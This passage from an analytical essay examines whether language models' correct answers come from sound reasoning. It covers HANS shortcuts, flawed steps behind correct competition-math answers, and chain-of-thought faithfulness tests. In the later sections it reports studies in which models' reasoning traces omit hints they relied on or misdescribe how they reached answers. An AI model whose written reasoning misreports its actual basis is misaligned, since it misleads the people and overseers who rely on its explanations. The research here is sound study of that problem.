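Over the whole dataset, "not" has a coverage of 0.64 and a productivity of 0.61, which gives an expected score of 57 percent. On the test items, its coverage is 0.77 and its productivity is 0.52, so the expected score is only about 52 percent. "Not" alone therefore can't explain BERT's results. Niven and Kao found weaker cues in common words such as "is", "do" and "are", and they think BERT learned when to ignore "not" and use other cues.

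For their decisive test, they added a copy of each item with the claim negated, so that the other warrant became the right choice. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, for example, the right warrant is that all other search engines redirect to it. Each pair of warrants now appears twice with opposite answers. A model that uses only the warrants makes the same choice both times, so it is right once and scores 50 percent. BERT was given the whole argument, but it averaged 50 percent and reached 53 percent in its best run.

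Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That is a fair description of these trained models, but they had only 1,210 training examples, and the result doesn't show what BERT could have learned from more or better data. Niven and Kao's argument from BERT's best scores is weaker. They note that BERT scored 71 percent with the warrants alone, and that adding the reason raised this by four points and adding the claim raised it by two, which together account for the full 77. But these gains compare the best runs of separately trained models. In the median run, adding either one lowered BERT's score.

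### What a reversed cue can show about one answer

HANS and the reversed arguments use the same method. The researcher finds a surface cue that predicts the right answer on the usual test items, then writes new items where following the cue gives the wrong answer. A low score on the new items may only mean that they are harder, so the researcher should also check that the model's errors follow the cue, as they did on HANS, and that people who know the task can solve the new items.

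Such a test measures a model's policy, meaning how it answers many items of a certain kind. The more rigid the policy, the more we can infer about a single answer. BERT's results on HANS include a rigid case and a looser one.

For passive sentences like "The senators were helped by the managers", BERT answered "entailed" regardless of who had helped whom. It was therefore right on every entailed pair and wrong on every non-entailed one. This clearly fails the sensitivity test described earlier, since BERT's answer stayed the same when the correct answer changed.

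BERT was less consistent when two nouns were joined by "and". If the doctors saw the presidents and the tourists, it follows that the doctors saw the tourists, but not that the presidents saw the tourists. BERT answered "entailed" for 77 percent of the entailed pairs like this and 61 percent of the non-entailed ones, so it was right on 39 percent of the non-entailed pairs. Meaning made some difference to its answers, but the scores can't show which right answers came from meaning and which from word overlap.

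### Whether the data are to blame

These models arguably learned what their training data supported. Only 261 high-overlap pairs in the MultiNLI training data went against the lexical overlap heuristic, and 133 of those had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. A model could classify those 133 correctly with a second shortcut, by labeling every pair with that pattern "contradiction".

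McCoy and colleagues largely agree. They cite separate work showing that BERT could tell subjects from objects well enough to choose the right verb form. Yet on HANS, BERT scored zero on non-entailed pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". BERT probably had the grammatical information but hadn't learned from MultiNLI to use it for inference. When the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to almost 100 percent, while its MultiNLI score barely changed.

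The scores depended on the model as well as the training data. One of the other models, SPINN, received a grammatical analysis of each sentence along with the words. It scored 11 percent on the non-entailed constituent pairs, while ESIM, which read the words in order, scored 1 percent after training on the same dataset. SPINN's advantage was small, and both scores were far below chance.

Better data also didn't stop BERT from relying on shortcuts. McCoy and colleagues repeated the retraining with some sentence types left out. In one run, the added data included passive sentences only in non-entailed pairs, and BERT then got every *entailed* passive pair wrong. It had apparently learned that a passive premise never entails the hypothesis. On comparison sentences from another dataset, the full HANS-like training raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 28 to 73 percent for short sentences,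 but only from 26 to 33 percent for long ones.

The objection is mostly right about the cause and points to a useful remedy, but it doesn't make the original scores better evidence of inference. Gururangan and colleagues note that clues like these don't make any single example incorrect; the fault is in the mix of examples. Similarly, the models' answers were individually right but together were poor evidence that the models could do the task. McCoy and colleagues also point out that when a heuristic usually gives the right output, training offers little incentive to learn anything better. Rewarding a model based on outcomes has the same weakness.

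### Disguised puzzles and red herrings in 2026

These models are all old and learned the task from labeled sentence pairs. Current language models have far broader training, so the HANS scores are not evidence that they still follow the three heuristics, and it is unclear whether they do.

The data still contain clues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) describes classifiers that did well on the hypotheses alone, even when language models rather than people had written them. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses worked much better on other language models' hypotheses than on SNLI's, which suggests that hypotheses written by different models share patterns that differ from those in SNLI.

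More recently, researchers have studied changes in how a problem is presented. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys this work and counts it as a robustness failure when a model seems to perform adequately but its answers change with small variations, such as a rewording or an irrelevant detail.

Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, gave probability problems to models from eight companies, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1. They ran each model with and without step-by-step reasoning and asked every question four times. Average accuracy was 96 percent on 50 textbook problems but 59 percent on 20 counterintuitive problems. The best configuration, ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning, scored 84 percent on the second set.

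That contrast alone doesn't show that the models used shortcuts, since the counterintuitive problems may just be harder. A better comparison used well-known paradoxes. The models were nearly perfect on all of them except Simpson's paradox, but when Avena and colleagues changed the stories and kept the mathematics, performance fell by more than 20 percent on average. This figure is also rough, because stronger models sometimes recognised the original puzzle, which would make the drop smaller, and an unfamiliar story may take more effort to interpret, which would make it larger.

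They reverse a cue in one of their problems, much as Niven and Kao did. In the classic Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for the car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a sheep and offers a switch. Switching wins the car two times in three. In the new version, the contestant wants one particular sheep, which belongs to a billionaire who will pay to get it back. The host doesn't know that this "golden" sheep is special. He picks at random among the other doors that hide a sheep, and the one he opens reveals the ordinary sheep.

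If the contestant first picked the golden sheep, the host had to show the ordinary one. If they picked the car, he would show the ordinary one half the time. They can't have picked the ordinary sheep, because the host has just revealed it. The chance that the golden sheep is behind the contestant's own door is therefore

$$\frac{\tfrac13}{\tfrac13+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12}=\frac23,$$

and the contestant should stay. Several models answered "switch". The doors and the host's offer seem to have prompted the famous answer, although the reasoning behind it no longer applies. Those models might also have given "switch" to the classic puzzle without working it out, and been right. But this is a single problem, and it can't show how common such recall is.

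Avena and colleagues also added wrong suggestions to the prompts. A wrong answer on its own lowered accuracy by 11 percent relative to the original score, and one with an invented justification lowered it by 7 percent. When the justification came from another model that had got the problem wrong, accuracy fell by 34 percent. Step-by-step reasoning had helped most models on the counterintuitive problems, but it did not clearly reduce the effect of wrong suggestions.

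Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested distraction on a larger scale, with 38 models and 60 unpublished problems in graduate microeconomics. Each problem had two versions, one of which included an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long, that did not change the correct answer. The models answered 58.7 percent of the problems correctly without the passage. Adding it lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. Accuracy fell by 11.4 points for models that reason by default and by 13.9 points for models with no reasoning mode, a difference that could easily be chance.

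Akimitsu overstates what a red herring can show by arguing that it separates recalling a familiar pattern from working out the answer. The word overlap in HANS favors one particular answer, so a model that relies on it makes predictable errors. But an irrelevant passage can mislead a model in many ways, and it could also distract a person who was reasoning properly. The experiment included no people for comparison.

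The exam is more informative about how answers and reasoning go wrong together. When the prompt asked for an explanation, the red herring reduced correct answers from 62.2 to 49.1 percent and correct reasoning from 57.9 to 45.9 percent, as graded by another language model. The share of answers that followed from the reasoning shown hardly changed, at 85.9 percent without the red herring and 84.6 percent with it. So the red herring seems mostly to have produced wrong answers that followed from wrong reasoning.

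Without the red herring, 62.2 percent of answers were correct but only 57.9 percent of explanations were. Correct answers with no explanation could account for this whole gap of 4.3 points, so it is not clear evidence of right answers with wrong reasoning. Akimitsu counted a missing explanation as incorrect reasoning, and 6.8 percent of these responses had none. GPT-5.5, for instance, often returned only a word or a number.

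## Mathematical solutions graded step by step

When a model writes out its reasoning, a grader can grade the steps as well as the answer. Since 2025, several research groups have done this for competition mathematics, using people or other language models as graders. They found flawed reasoning behind 14 to 97 percent of correct answers, depending on the study. Most of that difference comes from which problems the researchers chose and what they counted as a flaw.

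### Six kinds of flaw

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* gives the most detailed breakdown. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with outcome rewards and gave it 170 problems. Thirty came from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), 40 from the easier American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), 50 from the MATH-500 set of school competition problems, and 50 from OlympiadBench. The model answered each problem four times. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of the ways bad reasoning had led to right answers. Four PhD students with advanced training in mathematics then graded the solutions and sorted the flawed ones.

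| Kind of flaw | Example | Count | Would a small repair save the example? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't 0, when the solution is x = 2 | 34 | Yes |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 | No |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Checking that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, then concluding that it always is | 21 | Only by adding a proof |
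| Miracle steps | Suddenly writing x = 1003 after confused steps that don't lead to it | 21 | No |
| Unverified assumptions | Assuming a triangle is equilateral, when the largest area does come from an equilateral one | 18 | Only by adding a proof |
| Outcome irrelevance | Getting x = −5 instead of 5, when the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 | Yes |

The last column applies the repair test described earlier, which replaces a false step with the nearest true one, and isn't part of the taxonomy. By that test, the numerical coincidences and miracle steps, 43 of the 131 flaws, are lucky correct answers. Another 39 rest on true claims that the model never proved. The remaining 49 look mostly harmless, with some exceptions, because the grading instructions put pairs of errors that cancel out under outcome irrelevance. The train problem from earlier would go there too.

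In all, the graders found flaws in 152 of this model's 403 correct answers, so the table evidently leaves some out. If a third of the 152 were lucky, about one in eight of the model's correct answers would be lucky.

The format of AIME answers makes some coincidentally correct answers more likely. Answers have to be whole numbers, so when the result is a fraction m/n, the problem usually asks for m + n. The grading instructions describe a solver who calculates a probability as 9/20 instead of 7/22 and still gets the right answer, because the numerator and denominator add up to 29 in both fractions.

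One of the model's own solutions is lucky in a less obvious way. A point goes through six rounds of the same three moves: reflect it in the x-axis, shift it up by 2, and reflect it in the y-axis. It ends at (−7, −1), and the question is where it started. The model counted each move as a whole round, so it undid only two rounds instead of six. It still got the right answer, (−7, −1), because every two rounds bring a point back to where it was. With four rounds, the right answer would have been the same, but the model's method would have given (−7, 3).

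### Where miracle steps come from

In the paper's main example of a miracle step, the model is asked to find all pairs of functions f and g on the positive integers that satisfy a complicated equation. It tries f(n) = n with g(n) = n, then f(n) = n + 1 with g(n) = n, and finds that neither works. Next it tries f(n) = n with g(n) = 1, which is the correct answer. It checks this only for n = 1 and then gives a faulty argument that there are no other solutions.

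The researchers suspected that in such cases the model already had the answer. To test this, they made it give a final answer with no working. They collected its top 64 candidates using beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations at each token. The correct answer was among the 64 for 33 to 73 percent of problems, depending on the benchmark. It was among them for 83 percent of the problems with miracle steps and 63 percent of those with other kinds of flaw.

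They conclude that the model probably memorized many of these answers during its initial training, and they reject three other explanations as insufficient. Their case against blind guessing is good because AIME answers run from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one only 6.4 percent of the time.

The case against the other two explanations is weaker. The researchers argue that the problems can't be easy, because even with reasoning, the model solves fewer than 20 percent of the competition problems on its first attempt. But one attempt with reasoning isn't comparable to 64 attempts without it. They also argue that if the model were estimating, it should do much worse on OlympiadBench, where answers can be formulas or functions, yet its results were "comparable" across benchmarks. But those results ranged from 33 to 73 percent, which is a wide range to call comparable.

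One of the paper's examples looks like estimation. An AIME question about a game with a pile of tokens asks for how many pile sizes up to 2,024 the second player can force a win. The correct answer, 809, is two fifths of 2,024, rounded down. The model's other candidates include 1,012, 506 and 1,518, which are a half, a quarter and three quarters of 2,024, and 675 and 1,350, which are within one of a third and two thirds. The model seems to have been trying simple fractions of 2,024. A memorized answer should appear at or near the top of the list, but a list of 64 candidates could easily include the correct answer through educated guessing.

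The miracle step in the functions problem could also be a guess, since it is the third simple pair the model tried. The comparison between 83 and 63 percent is also inconclusive, because if it covers all 21 miracle steps in the table, the difference is about four cases. The researchers acknowledge that the link to memorization is only a correlation. A better test would be to change the numbers in the problems, or use problems published after the model's training, and see whether miracle steps became rarer.

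The probe shows that the model often has access to the right answer without writing any steps, but not that the model used that access when it wrote the flawed solutions.

### Leading models on questions that reward bad reasoning

To find out whether larger models have the same problem, the researchers collected 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. They gave each question once to four leading models of 2025, and people graded the solutions. GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, 4 of them with flawed reasoning. The reasoning was also flawed in 8 of 27 correct answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model.

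These error rates would probably be lower on an ordinary test, because the researchers chose questions on which bad reasoning was known to reach the right answer. The samples are also small. GPT-5's rate of 14 percent (4 out of 29) has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 31 percent.

The published examples suggest that the stronger models were more often careless than lucky. One question asks how many pairs of positive numbers a and b satisfy

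$$(1+2a)(2+2b)(2a+b)=32ab.$$

There is exactly one such pair, a = 1/2 and b = 1. Claude found it by trial, tried some others that failed, and claimed there were no more. GPT-5 didn't consider that a denominator in its working might be zero. An examiner would take marks off both solutions, but neither reached the answer by coincidence, the way cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4.

The rate for o4-mini may be too high. Its solutions were so short that the graders sometimes couldn't tell whether they were valid. Models of this kind reason at length before writing a solution for the user, so a step missing from the solution may still have been in the reasoning.

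### Right bounds without proofs

With inequalities, finding the answer is often much easier than proving it. Suppose a problem asks for the largest C such that a + b ≥ C√(ab) for all positive a and b. Setting a = b = 1 gives 2 ≥ C, so C can't be larger than 2. That is the correct answer, but the solver still has to show that a + b ≥ 2√(ab) for all positive a and b. A model that tries a few easy values and stops has skipped this second step.

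Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, tested 29 models on 200 new problems of this sort, which they call IneqMath. Medalists at the International Mathematical Olympiad level wrote the problems. The models had to find the best constant in 96 of them and, in the other 104, choose which of six options described the relation between two expressions. The researchers instructed the models to give rigorous steps.

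Language models did the grading. One checked the final answer, and four others looked for conclusions drawn from a few examples, missing steps, decimal approximations in place of exact values, and arithmetic errors. A solution counted as correct only if it passed all five checks.

Grok 3 mini, a model from xAI, got the most answers right, but its score fell from 71.5 to 6.0 percent when the steps counted, because 131 of its 143 right answers failed at least one of the other checks. OpenAI's o3 got fewer answers right but reasoned better. Its score fell from 37.0 to 21.0 percent, with only 32 of its 74 right answers failing. These runs were limited to 10,000 tokens per response. With a higher limit, o3's score with steps counted levelled off at around 31 percent.

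The drop reflects how rarely the models proved their answers more than how often they were right by luck. On average across the models, the judges found missing steps in 85.0 percent of all responses, right or wrong, conclusions drawn from a few examples in 59.7 percent, and arithmetic errors in only 6.8 percent. Trying equal values for the variables is also a good way to guess the best constant in many inequalities, so it is a shortcut that often works, like the "altogether" cue in word problems. But some right answers will have been plain guesses, since always choosing the most common relation would be right on 26 percent of the six-option problems.

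If proofs are written in a formal notation, a program can check them more reliably than a language model can. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) uses this approach in a set of tests called ProofGrid. It compares scores on one ProofGrid task, writing short proofs in propositional logic, with scores for final answers on MATH-500.

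| Model | Right answers on MATH-500 | Valid proofs on the logic task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 35% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 94% |

The two columns measure different skills on different problems, so they don't show that the gap between answers and reasoning disappears in the strongest models. A model can be good at competition mathematics without being familiar with formal logic. On a harder ProofGrid task, o3 produced valid proofs only 22 percent of the time. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often wrote proofs with a faulty step that they would reject if shown it on its own. These errors seem to come from poor execution rather than from not knowing the rule.

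Akimitsu's economics exam included newer models and graded answers and reasoning on the same problems, so it is closer to a like-for-like comparison. It showed no clear gap between answer and reasoning scores.

### More attempts, more lucky answers

Researchers often report a measure called pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N attempts gives the right answer. Suppose that on each attempt at a problem, a model finds the answer by sound reasoning with probability s and by luck with probability ℓ. The chance of at least one right answer in N independent attempts is

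$$1-(1-s-\ell)^N,$$

while the chance of at least one sound solution is

$$1-(1-s)^N.$$

If the model can't solve the problem at all, s is zero and the second probability stays at zero however large N is, but the first still approaches 1 as N grows. For example, a program that picks a random integer from 0 to 999 has a 64 percent chance of hitting the answer to an AIME problem at least once in 1,024 tries.

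The small model from the miracle-steps study got the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts on about 58 percent of the 2024 AIME problems. The figure was 26.7 percent when an attempt counted only if Gemini 2.5 Pro also accepted its reasoning.

Faulty reasoning can lie behind correct answers even in the attempts one would actually use. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people grade solutions from general-purpose Llama 3 models and math-specialized Qwen2.5-Math models. The problems came from MATH, AIME and the olympiad set Omni-MATH. For each problem, the researchers generated many attempts, up to 256 in some tests, and used a separate scoring model to help choose one.

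More attempts generally raised the share of right answers and the share of sound solutions, but the gap between the two remained. Flawed reasoning was more common on harder problems. On AIME, it was also more common in general-purpose models than in specialized ones. Even the smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had a lower rate there than a Llama model with 70 billion. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's skipped steps and logical errors. In one solution, the Llama model wrote seven headings for steps such as deriving a formula and simplifying it, carried out none of them, and still gave the correct answer, 245.

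*Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (Deng, 2026) reports the highest rate of flawed reasoning. Deng trained Mathstral-7B, a mathematics model, with outcome rewards while showing it wrong solutions to unrelated problems. This raised its pass@1024 from 58.4 to 72.6 percent on the 2025 AIME and from 62.7 to 71.7 percent on the 2026 AIME. Deng presents the gain as evidence that training expanded what the model could do. But the untrained model scored no better than the 64 percent expected from random numbers, so we need to know how the trained model got its extra answers.

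Deng therefore audited 239 correct attempts at AIME problems from 2024 to 2026. The trained model produced 174 of them, on problems that at least one of three comparison models never got right. The comparison models produced the other 65, on problems the trained model never got right. Two language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, graded the solutions blind and independently. They agreed on 228, and Deng settled the other 11 with a further run of Claude and a manual review. In 231 of the 239 solutions, or 96.7 percent, the answer depended on a flawed step. The other 8 were acceptable, and all came from the trained model.

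A problem about sums of cubes shows how far the reasoning could be from a proof. The trained model writes that x³ and x always leave the same remainder when divided by 27, which is false for x = 2. It then treats a list of numbers as evenly spaced when they aren't, and calculates their sum as 27 × 545. This product is 14,715, which would have led to the wrong answer, 715, but the model writes 14,735, and the last three digits happen to be the correct answer, 735.

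The model got this problem right in 6 of 4,096 attempts. Random guessing would be expected to succeed about 4 times in that many attempts, so chance is enough to explain the correct answers. The model is unlikely to have memorized the answer, because the problem is newer than its training data.

Another problem, which needs a different explanation, is to find the last three digits of the number of divisors of 17017¹⁷ that leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 12. The trained model gave the right answer 74 times, far more often than chance, but only 5 of those solutions were rigorous, and the reasoning in the other 69 was wrong. Each divisor is a product of powers of 7, 11, 13 and 17, with exponents from 0 to 17. The condition on the remainder reduces to two rules about which exponents must both be even or both odd, and which must differ in this respect. Together, the rules leave a quarter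 of the 18⁴ divisors, which is 26,244. Any two independent rules of this kind would also leave a quarter, so many of the 69 solutions may have reached the right count from the wrong rules.

The 96.7 percent can't be taken as the rate for AIME problems in general. Deng's selection leaves out every problem that all four models got right at least once, and sound solutions are most likely on those problems. Still, the audit seriously weakens the claim of expanded ability. The trained model produced no sound solution to most of the problems it newly "solved", and the 8 acceptable solutions cover only three problems.

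### Why the rates differ

| Study | Models and problems | Graders | Correct answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* | Two versions of Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | People | 44 of 316 (14%) |
| Same | Same models, AIME 2024 | People | 29 of 71 (41%) |
| Same | Same models, AMC 2023 | People | 107 of 236 (45%) |
| Same | Same models, OlympiadBench | People | 124 of 236 (53%) |
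| Same | GPT-5, selected questions | People | 4 of 29 (14%) |
| Sheng and colleagues | o3, new inequality problems | Language models | 32 of 74 (43%) |
| Sheng and colleagues | Grok 3 mini, new inequality problems | Language models | 131 of 143 (92%) |
| Deng | Four small models, selected AIME problems | Language models | 231 of 239 (97%) |

The first four rows combine results from the model trained with outcome rewards and a version that the same researchers trained with rewards for its reasoning. With the same models and graders, the rate still varies almost fourfold, and the main reason is probably difficulty. If a model is right by luck in 2 percent of its attempts and by sound reasoning in 80 percent, one in 41 of its correct answers is lucky. On a harder problem where it is still right by luck 2 percent of the time but by sound reasoning only 2 percent, half of its correct answers are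 lucky. AMC is an exception, since its rate was slightly higher than AIME's even though its problems are easier, but the AIME figure rests on only 71 answers.

The same arithmetic explains why a rate can fall as models improve, even if they are just as likely to guess correctly on the problems they can't solve.

The definition of a flawed solution also matters. Wang and colleagues allowed their graders to ignore minor errors that didn't affect the answer, yet a small correction would fix two of the four flawed solutions they publish. In one, the model needs the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It calculates the sum as 3.31758 instead of about 3.847, but the whole-number part is 3 either way. In the other, it misreads the number of 24s in a tower of powers and finds that the last digit is 6, which is also correct for the actual tower. A third solution shows that a value of 17 is possible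 without proving that it is the maximum. Only the fourth, which has seven empty headings, is clearly a lucky correct answer.

Graders also differ in strictness on the same solutions. People found flaws in 304 of the 859 correct solutions in the first four rows, while Gemini 2.5 Pro found flaws in 388.

Formal proof checkers are stricter still. *ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which several models wrote many proofs in ordinary language that graders judged fully correct, but almost never managed a formal proof of the same statements. The models often left the formal proofs incomplete or cited library results that don't exist, so these failures don't show that the ordinary proofs were wrong.

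## Experiments that test whether the written reasoning produced the answer

A grader can find bad steps by reading a trace, but can't tell whether the answer depended on them. To test this dependence, called the basing relation, researchers alter the question or the trace and see whether the answer changes. Machine learning researchers call a trace "faithful" if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

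### Hints that the trace leaves out

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues placed worked examples before a question to push the model toward a particular answer. Suppose, for illustration, that the correct option in every example is A. If a model then picks A on a question where it would otherwise have picked C, the examples must have swayed it, and a complete account of its reasoning would mention them. According to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the traces gave other reasons for the favored answer and left out the examples. Later models do the same. When reasoning models relied on hints in a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, they mentioned those hints less than 20 percent of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026).

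A trace that omits the hint is incomplete, but its steps may still have affected the answer. The examples could have led the model to write a slanted argument for A and then base its answer on that argument. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) therefore retests traces that fail the hint test. It replaces each whole trace with three dots and counts the original as faithful if the answer changes.

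### Cutting and corrupting the steps

Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning traces of a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tests, sampling 100 traces for each question. In one experiment, they cut each trace off after each sentence in turn and asked the model to answer without further reasoning. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. One question states that 30 percent of a fictional people own a TV and that 24 percent of those own at least four TVs, so 7.2 percent of all the people own at least four. When the mistaken sentence gave 20 percent instead of 24, the model calculated 6 percent, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67 percent.

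The trace changed the model's answer more than 60 percent of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model could already answer 82 to 96 percent of the science questions correctly without a trace. On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the larger model did.

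Two further experiments tested whether the trace helped the model in ways other than through its stated reasoning. Replacing the trace with a row of dots brought no gain in accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning didn't come just from having more tokens to compute over. Rewording the trace hardly affected accuracy, so the model probably wasn't storing useful information in its choice of words.

Jia and Mu repeated the mistake experiment on newer models. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model:

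| Test | Normal accuracy | Continuations that followed the altered step to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because Jia and Mu altered numbers and operators in the GSM8K traces but inserted false statements in the others, so they also ran a test with the two kinds of error swapped. False statements misled the model in only 6.5 percent of GSM8K continuations, while wrong numbers misled it in 64.5 percent of continuations on the harder arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard. Task difficulty evidently matters more than the kind of error.

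Jia and Mu's experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that the model ignores its own reasoning on easy tasks. A model that passes over one wrong number may still write out the rest of the correct solution, and its answer may well depend on those new steps. It is also unclear how often the models passed over the error silently rather than correcting it openly. Jia and Mu used a language model to sort these cases, and the share it labeled as silent ranged from 4 to 89 percent across four wordings of its instructions.

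A flaw's position in the reasoning also matters. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) tracked how probable each answer was after every step. The model often settled on its answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ended, and the later steps left the probability unchanged. Stopping at that point shortened traces by up to 55 percent with little effect on performance. A flaw after that point probably didn't produce the answer. The later steps can still be useful, because a check that finds no mistake also leaves the answer unchanged.

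### Arguing for the wrong answer

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) inserts a whole argument instead of a single wrong step. Its 7,186 items cover seven areas, including mathematics, code and law. For each item, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. The tested model first answers the question normally, then answers it again with this argument at the start of its reasoning, as if the model had written it.

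A model counts as faithful on an item if it meets two conditions. First, its reasoning, explanation and answer must agree in each run, unless the model openly explains why it changed its position. Second, the planted argument must change the conclusion of either its reasoning or its answer. Han and colleagues included only items on which the planted argument opposed the model's original conclusion, because otherwise an unchanged answer would not show whether the argument had any effect.

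Twelve open models failed on 49.7 percent of these items. Qwen3-32B was faithful on 73 percent and Magistral Small on 26 percent. The models scored lowest on code (24 percent) and mathematics (28 percent) and highest on law (70 percent). Han and colleagues think this is because an error in mathematics forces the model to change direction to reach a correct answer, and models often do this without saying so. In law, several conclusions may be defensible.

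Most failures were contradictions that appeared only after the researchers planted the argument, so the 49.7 percent doesn't measure how often ordinary traces fail to explain their answers. The definition also counts good behavior as failure. A model that spots the flaw, explains it and returns to its original answer fails the second condition because neither of its conclusions has changed, while a model that follows the bad argument consistently to a wrong answer passes.

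Han and colleagues also compared two models at different stages of training. Adding reinforcement learning after training on worked examples lowered the score from 60 to 46 percent for MiMo-7B and from 61 to 51 percent for Olmo-3-7B. But a MiMo model trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 59 percent, about the same as the untrained version. These drops may partly reflect models getting better at overriding a bad argument, which this test can't distinguish from a loss of faithfulness.

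### Lucky, or right for reasons it didn't write down

Whether the steps are valid and whether they produced the answer are separate questions. In each cell below, the answer is correct.

| | The text produced the answer | The text did not produce the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid text** | The model solved the problem in writing | The model recalled the answer and added a correct derivation |
| **Invalid text** | Two errors canceled out, as in the train problem | The model guessed, recalled the answer, or computed it soundly without writing the computation down |

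When a correct answer follows invalid written reasoning, the model may have been lucky, or it may have computed the answer soundly but described the computation inaccurately. A lucky model will probably get similar problems wrong, while one that computed soundly will keep getting them right, although its explanations will mislead anyone who relies on them.

There is good evidence that a model's written reasoning can misreport how it reached its answer. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted simple errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the traces of models that reason first and then write a separate response. In one example, the trace ends with an answer of $20, but the response gives the correct $18. Three DeepSeek-R1 models did this on 55 to 78 percent of school word problems with a planted error, and openly corrected the error on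 fewer than 6 percent. Guessing would not produce the right free-form number that often, so the models must have worked out the answer outside the corrupted trace.

Phan and colleagues tested two simpler explanations for the effect. One was that the models had memorized the answers, but the effect persisted on newly written problems. The other was that the models ignored the trace and solved the problem again in the response. The effect also persisted when the researchers hid the question or made the response begin with "Based on my thinking above". The models could still have solved the problem again, because traces often repeat the numbers in the question.

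The effect was much weaker when nobody had planted an error. On the same school problems, the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reached a wrong conclusion in 17.5 percent of its ordinary traces and gave the right answer anyway in about one in nine of those. A model is less likely to notice an error it has just made than a planted one it would never make. Phan and colleagues also judged traces only by their conclusions, so they would count a trace like the one in the train problem, where two errors cancel, as correct. We can't tell from their figures how many flawed positives are cases of bad reporting.

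Models sometimes recover much less often from planted errors. Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, started solutions to 100 competition problems with a flawed step and had Qwen3-4B finish them. It got 20 right. After training with outcome rewards on ordinary problems it got 19, and after training that included flawed openings it got 24. Both trained versions scored 41 percent on problems without a planted error, up from 31 percent. Each figure for the flawed openings has a standard error of about 4 points, and Amjith and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between 19 and 24 could be chance, although their abstract describes 24 as substantially better. Their suggestion that ordinary training makes models easier to mislead is based on a difference of one problem, 19 right instead of 20.

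### Looking inside the model

Some researchers look directly for computation that the written reasoning leaves out. Each layer of a model represents every token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. In activation patching, an experimenter copies hidden states from one run into another and checks whether the output changes.

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, copied hidden states from written solutions into runs where the model had to answer the same question immediately. Even when the written solution had ended in a wrong answer, at least one copied state produced the right answer in all but six cases. This was a lenient test, because the researchers tried many positions and layers and needed only one success. But the successes weren't random, since *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions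 for Direct Answers* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could predict from a single state whether copying it would work.

Information in a hidden state may still play no part in the answer. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a classifier that read the hidden states could partly predict after the first step which solutions would fail, and it did better than one that read the text. But patching states from correct solutions into failing ones made the output incoherent and reduced accuracy to zero. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues trained a tiny model on number puzzles. They could read from its hidden states whether it was on course for a correct answer, but pushing the states in the "correct" direction didn't reliably help.

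### An experiment to separate the two readings

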